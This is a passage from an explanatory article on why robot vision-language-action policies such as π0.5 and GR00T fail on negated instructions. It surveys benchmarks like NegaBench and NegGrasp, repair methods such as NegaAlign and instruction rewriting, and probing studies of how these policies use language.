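| The same, trained with typing errors | 98% | 88% | 79% | 70% |

The first two agents have the same architecture and differ only in their word vectors. Both learned the training instructions almost perfectly, but BERT's vectors raised accuracy by 42 points when both nouns were new, so the encoder caused much of the first agent's failure. The last two agents have the same encoder, and adding random typing errors to the training instructions raised accuracy by 23 points. The encoder and the training data can therefore both limit the same agent.

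The first encoder is also a literal bag of words, because it takes an average, which is the same in any word order. The agent could still reach 99% in training because the bed and the tray were the only possible destinations.

For negation, the experiment could reuse the task with the box and the book. One agent would receive CLIP's frozen text vectors, and another those of a sentence encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A third would receive a vector for the noun and an explicit marker for "not", to make the negation as easy as possible to detect. The marker would have to be large enough to influence the policy. Each agent would train on 6, 40 and 100 negated nouns in separate runs, with results on a validation set used to choose when to stop.

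If the agent with the explicit marker also went to the excluded object after practising with six nouns, a better text encoder alone would probably not fix the problem. If that agent handled new nouns well after practising with 40 and the CLIP agent did not, the CLIP vectors would be the likely cause. The CLIP agent might still catch up at 100 nouns, which would mean its vectors contain what the policy needs but take more examples to learn from.

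## Negated instructions in robot policies built on language models

Many recent robot policies no longer use CLIP's text encoder. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, which processes text with a full language model, and learns from robot demonstrations to output movements. Language models can handle negation fairly well. In ConceptGraphs, for example, GPT-4 did far better than CLIP similarity on negated queries. But a policy built on a language model may still fail to leave the mug alone when told to. After ordinary fine-tuning, three well-known VLAs carried out only 1% to 15% of the negated instructions in a benchmark designed to test such instructions.

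### What replaces the text encoder

Two of these policies, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, build on PaliGemma, which combines the language model Gemma with a SigLIP image encoder. They therefore still contain a contrastively trained encoder, but only for images. The third, NVIDIA's GR00T, has a Qwen language model in its backbone.

These models also keep a separate vector for each token of the instruction instead of compressing the whole instruction into one. The backbone processes the text tokens together with tokens that represent patches of the camera image. In π0 and π0.5, another network, the action expert, then uses the results to generate the next stretch of movement.

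These policies therefore lack two of the usual causes of failure on negated instructions, a text encoder whose training hardly required it to represent "not" and a cosine similarity that cannot use it. The policy's own training could still cause failures, because its instructions name things to act on and almost never things to avoid.

### Scores below chance on NegaBench

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* introduces NegaBench (a different benchmark from NegBench, which tests captions). It tests a simulated two-armed robot in ten scenarios, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. Every negated instruction has affirmative counterparts that apply to the same scene and require the same skills. An attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes the task and respects every exclusion.

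The policies first trained on 1,560 demonstrations with affirmative instructions. π0.5 then scored as follows, with 100 attempts per instruction:

| Kind of exclusion | Example | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "place any food except the chips on the plate" | 91.59% | 3.50% |
| Attribute | "pick up the drink that is not red" | 88.00% | 0.50% |
| Comparison | "pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 89.00% | 7.00% |
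| Destination | "pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | 96.00% | 0.00% |
| Several at once | "pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 99.25% | 2.00% |
| Average | | 92.77% | 2.60% |

GR00T averaged 71.09% on affirmative and 1.05% on negated instructions, and π0 averaged 68.20% and 15.40%.

A policy that chose at random would do much better. For most of the 13 negated instructions, the appendix lists one permitted and one excluded behaviour, so a random choice would be right half the time. Two instructions about food permit two of three options. On the four instructions with several exclusions, a random policy would be right only a quarter of the time if it made each choice separately, such as the bottle and the plate. If the five kinds are weighted equally, random choice would score between 47% and 52%. Clumsy grasping would lower this, but a random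 policy that completed only 70% of its attempts would score about a third.

All three policies do much worse than they would by ignoring the negated phrase and guessing, so they tended to choose whatever the phrase named. Their training explains this well, because "red" had appeared only in instructions to pick up something red. The agents that Hill and colleagues trained without a pretrained encoder showed the same tendency after practising "not" with only six nouns.

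π0's higher score is not good evidence that it understands negation better. Nearly all of its advantage comes from scenarios in which it often picked the wrong object anyway. When asked for a full or an empty cup, it succeeded 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and it also scored 52% on "the cup that is not full".

Preserving the language model's abilities more carefully did not help much either. APT, a policy trained in two stages for this purpose, scored 75.46% on affirmative instructions and 8.20% on negated ones.

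### How the instruction reaches the action

Another experiment in *Tell Robot What Not to Do* traced how the instruction affects the robot's movements. It gave the policy two affirmative instructions for the same scene, one for the permitted object and one for the excluded object, and measured how much the predicted actions differed. It then repeated the measurement, blocking one connection at a time.

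Blocking the action expert from attending to the text tokens hardly changed the difference in the deeper layers, but blocking the image tokens from attending to the text tokens reduced it almost to zero. The instruction therefore affects the action expert mainly through the image tokens, by changing how the backbone represents the scene. CLIPort is similar in that it multiplies visual features by a sentence vector.

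This suggests how a policy could fail on "not the mug" even if its text tokens represented the phrase perfectly. The policy has to mark the bowl in its image representation, but its backbone learned in training to mark whatever object the text names, which here is the mug. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because neither of its instructions contained a negation.

Changing the instruction has almost no effect on the image tokens in the early layers. In the middle layers, it mainly affects the tokens for the relevant objects, and in the last layers the effect spreads to the background.

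### NegaAlign and training on negated demonstrations

The obvious fix is to add demonstrations with negated instructions. The researchers recorded 800 of these, covering the same 13 instructions as the test. They also developed NegaAlign, which needs no new demonstrations. For each negated instruction, they listed by hand which affirmative instructions satisfy it and which one it excludes.

For the instruction "place any food except the chips on the plate", the training program first runs the unmodified policy on a scene twice, once with "place the fries on the plate" and once with "place the chips on the plate". It finds the image tokens that differ most between the two runs, then trains a few small added layers until the negated instruction produces nearly the same tokens at those positions as the fries instruction does. The rest of the policy stays frozen, so it should then act as if someone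 had asked for the fries.

Each added layer changes the state $h_t$ of an instruction token by

$$h'_t=h_t+g\,\Delta h_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is a learned shift towards the permitted instruction. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones.

The table gives the success rates of the repairs in per cent:

| Method | GR00T, affirmative | GR00T, negated | π0, affirmative | π0, negated | π0.5, affirmative | π0.5, negated |
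|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative demonstrations only | 71.09 | 1.05 | 68.20 | 15.40 | 92.77 | 2.60 |
| Negated demonstrations added | 75.46 | 68.85 | 71.68 | 71.25 | 91.41 | 88.60 |
| NegaAlign | 72.89 | 57.75 | 68.41 | 63.30 | 92.51 | 88.45 |
| Rewriting by a vision-language model | – | – | – | – | 71.58 | 55.70 |

After training on negated demonstrations, π0 did about as well on negated instructions as on affirmative ones, and π0.5 came within three points. Most of their remaining failures are therefore probably ordinary manipulation errors. NegaAlign matched this result for π0.5 with 4.6 hours of training instead of 179.9, but it did less well with the other two policies.

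Removing parts of NegaAlign gives some evidence that the image tokens matter most. When the researchers trained the added layers without matching the image tokens, π0.5 succeeded on only 21.35% of negated instructions. But this version's training compared only compressed summaries of the instructions, so it may not have changed the text tokens enough. Without the gate, π0.5 still succeeded on 86.65% of negated instructions, but its success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52% because the added layers changed those too.

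Both repairs were trained for and tested on the same set of instructions, which weakens them as evidence about negation. A lookup table that replaced each of the 13 negated instructions with its permitted counterpart would score roughly what π0.5 scores on affirmative instructions, about 93%, without representing negation. NegaAlign may have learned little more than such a table. It could turn "not red" into "green" because the permitted drink was always green. If so, it would fail in a scene with a red drink and a blue one.

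The results show that the frozen backbone represents these negated instructions differently, since the added layers had no other information that distinguished them. But 13 distinct sentences are easy to tell apart, as the "Task 5" strings in LIBERO showed. A test with new negated nouns would be much more informative.

### Rewriting the instruction

A robot can also avoid the problem by converting "the drink that is not red" to "the green drink" before the policy receives it. To test this, the researchers gave a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL the instruction and an overhead camera image, then passed the rewritten command to π0.5. Success on negated instructions rose from 2.60% to 55.70%, but success on affirmative ones fell from 92.77% to 71.58% because Qwen3-VL rewrote those too.

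The results varied widely between kinds of exclusion. Rewriting worked 94.00% of the time for attributes but only 25.50% for comparisons. Some of the rewritten commands show what went wrong:

| Original instruction | Rewritten command |
|---|---|
| "pick up the drink that is not red" | "pick up the green drink" |
| "place any food except the chips on the plate" | "place any food on the plate" |
| "pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | Unchanged |
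| Pick up the tomato, but keep it out of the box | "pick up the tomato and place it on the table" |

In the second example, the rewriting removed the exclusion. The last command is consistent with the exclusion, but its destination is not in the listed tomato tasks, which use only the box and the plate.

Unfamiliar wording alone can make a policy fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". They had a large language model compare the success rates of many wordings and derive 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Rewriting instructions according to these rules raised π0's success on 12 new tasks by 16% to 27% relative to no rewriting. They did not test negated instructions, but rules based on which wordings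 the policy handles well would probably help in rewriting those too.

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* concludes that rewriting is not effective in its setting. That is fair for the model it tested, but the comparison with NegaAlign is uneven because NegaAlign was trained on a handwritten list that matched each negated instruction with commands the policy could already follow, while Qwen3-VL was small and had no such list. A larger model that chose from the list might do much better.

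### Knives and steel bowls on a real robot

The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm with five negated instructions, each repeated 50 times. The policy had trained on 500 affirmative demonstrations.

| Instruction | π0.5 | π0.5 with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Put meat and vegetables on plates without mixing them | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
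| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the stainless-steel one | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Average | 12.4% | 88.8% |

On affirmative instructions, the success rate hardly changed (91.6% without NegaAlign and 90.8% with it).

The diamond task separates wording from skill especially well because its two instructions describe the same behaviour. The original policy succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts when told to clear the table "leaving the diamond on the table", but in 1 of 50 when told to put away everything "except the diamond". The policy had learned the behaviour, but only under the first wording.

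When asked directly, NegaAlign's adapted policy still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 attempts and put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25. Its results therefore did not come from making the robot avoid certain objects altogether.

The adapted policy failed 13 times in the knife task. It failed only twice in 25 attempts when asked for the spoon, so we would expect poor handling alone to cause about four failures in 50. The robot probably handed over the knife in several of the other failures, although the published counts don't separate the two kinds of error. As in simulation, training and testing used the same negated instructions, so the 88.8% average is weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a new prohibition.

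### Grasping an object without touching a forbidden part

Negation can also apply to part of an object, as in "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle". *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses such instructions in NegGrasp, a benchmark for systems that generate grasps for a simulated five-fingered hand. For each forbidden part, some of the recorded grasps touch it and others avoid it, so a suitable grasp always exists.

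The strongest existing system, DextER, uses a Qwen language model but touched the forbidden part in 57.9% of cases. Kim and colleagues blame its training data. They searched all 49,433 instructions in the dataset behind DextER for words such as "not", "avoid" and "without" and found only 23 instructions containing them. Most of these concerned outcomes such as dropping the object, and just five forbade touching a named part. Negation is far rarer in this dataset than in the captions of LAION-400M. Kim and colleagues also suspect that DextER treats any named part as a place to grasp, because part names had that meaning in training.

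The count shows that DextER had almost no chance to learn about prohibitions, but it does not show that more examples would be enough. Kim and colleagues did not train any system on negated instructions, although their benchmark includes 4,085 for that purpose. The gains from negated demonstrations on NegaBench make their explanation more plausible. Their suspicion about part names is harder to assess, because they do not compare DextER's grasps with and without the prohibition. The 57.9% violation rate could mean that the words "never touch the handle" make the hand more likely to touch the handle, or that they have no effect and the hand often touches it anyway.

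In their own system, the language model Gemma 4 splits the instruction into a positive request and a forbidden part, and another model, Find3D, locates that part on the object. The grasp generator never receives the prohibition. It refines 16 candidate grasps from random noise over 25 steps, and a geometric check then selects one that stays clear of the forbidden part, if any does.

Steering adds a correction during these steps. The generator predicts how the contact points should move for a permitted prompt ("grasp the mug by the body") and for a forbidden one ("grasp the mug by the handle"), giving velocities $v_A$ and $v_B$. If a candidate is heading for the forbidden part, the program uses

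$$v=v_A+w\,g_\perp$$

where $g_\perp$ is the component of $v_A-v_B$ at right angles to $v_A$, and $w$ is 4. For example, if $v_A$ is (1, 0) and $v_B$ is (0.8, 0.1), the difference is (0.2, −0.1). The program keeps only (0, −0.1), so the corrected velocity is (1, −0.4). The contact point moves away from the forbidden part without losing its movement towards the permitted one. The program also discards unpromising candidates twice along the way and copies better ones.

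| System | Touches the forbidden part | Touches the right part and avoids the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|
| DextER, original instruction | 57.9% | 34.1% |
| DextER, split instruction, best of 16 grasps | 29.9% | 51.5% |
| New generator, split instruction, best of 16 grasps | 19.6% | 58.6% |
| New generator with steering | 17.2% | 61.5% |

The full system cuts violations from 57.9% to 17.2%, but steering accounts for only 2.4 points of this. The standard deviation between repeated runs is 2.3 points, so the effect of steering could be noise. Most of the improvement comes from splitting the instruction and checking the finished grasps, which also help DextER, and from the new generator.

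When splitting the instructions, Gemma 4 failed to identify any forbidden part in only 6 of 2,843 test instructions. The test was probably easier than real use, since Gemma 4 had also written the instructions. The program enforces only one prohibition at a time, even when the instruction contains several.

The system divides the work much as Know-Thy-Not does for CLIP. It needs the geometric check as well as the rewriting, because "Grasp the mug by the body" does not rule out a finger on the handle.

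### Policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model can fail to follow an instruction even when it contains no negation. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took familiar scenes and changed only which object the instruction named, for example from ketchup to milk. The new object was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

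| Policy | Setting | Went for the object in the new instruction | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With six objects in each scene, a random choice would be right 17% of the time. The policies had nearly always taken the same object in these scenes during training, so they could predict the task from the picture.

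Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the instruction tokens inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning, so a policy can encode the new target and still pick up the old one.

The probes were an easy test, however. All the instructions had the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with only the object's name changing. The probes read the tokens of the instruction itself, so they would probably succeed even on an untrained network. The result shows that the policy retains the object's name, but not that it connects the name with the right object in the image. In one example from π0.5, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce.

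Jiang and colleagues also report that, by their attention measure, instruction tokens account for only about 2% to 28% of the total contribution to the actions. This is weak evidence that the policy neglects language, because the measure counts only direct attention to those tokens. In the blocking experiment from *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, the instruction affected the actions mostly through the image tokens, and this measure would count that influence as coming from the image.

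Their tests with random sentences give a better idea of when a policy uses language. In LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task, π0.5 still completed the original task 64.9% of the time when it received an unrelated sentence. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The same architecture learned to rely on the instruction when the scene in its training data didn't identify the task.

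A habit tied to the scene cannot explain the failures on NegaBench. In the same scenario, π0.5 succeeded 99% of the time when asked for the red or the green drink, but 1% of the time when asked for "the drink that is not red". If the scene alone had determined its choice, it could not have averaged more than 50% on the requests for the red and green drinks. It used the instruction to choose an object with or without the negation, but had never learned what "not" should change. We don't know how well its text tokens represented the negation, because neither study probed for "not".

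### New relations in familiar scenes

Relational instructions are also difficult for VLAs. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested π0.5 on new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. The model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks but only 21.4% of attempts at the new ones. When a spatial phrase, such as "the bowl to the right of the plate" instead of "the bowl to the right of the ramekin", distinguished identical objects, its success rate was 11.0%.

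That score alone does not show a particular weakness with relations, because π0.5 failed all 260 attempts when Hou and Zhao changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove. A likely cause of both results is that the policy repeats actions it learned for the scene instead of following the instruction.

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed single words to make instructions impossible to carry out, for example by replacing "on" with "under". In LIBERO-Goal, the policy π0.5 still completed the original task 93.6% of the time. An unrelated sentence almost always made it fail, so the policy must use some of the wording to identify the task, but it evidently doesn't need the preposition. This resembles bag-of-words behaviour, but it could be a result of training on ten instructions, which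 a policy can tell apart without representing their grammar. The policy also had no demonstrations of how to refuse an impossible request.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by shifting attention towards the instruction while the policy runs. On LIBERO-Goal instructions with changed prepositions, the method reduced how often π0 completed the original task from 76.4% to 36.4%, but π0.5's rate rose slightly, to 96.2%. Because no correct action was available, π0's lower rate shows only that the altered word now disrupts the behaviour.

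More varied demonstrations helped in Hou and Zhao's experiments, but the benefit depended on the rest of the training data. After training on five new tasks and one original task, π0.5 succeeded on 28% of attempts at the new tasks, up from zero. When the training set included all 40 original tasks, it succeeded on only 4%. In many of the original tasks, the policy can predict what to do from the scene alone, so training on them does little to make it use the instruction.

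Negated demonstrations made up about a third of the training episodes on NegaBench, and its scenes required the policy to use the instruction to choose between objects. A few hundred negated demonstrations might have much less effect in a large dataset where the scene usually predicts the task.
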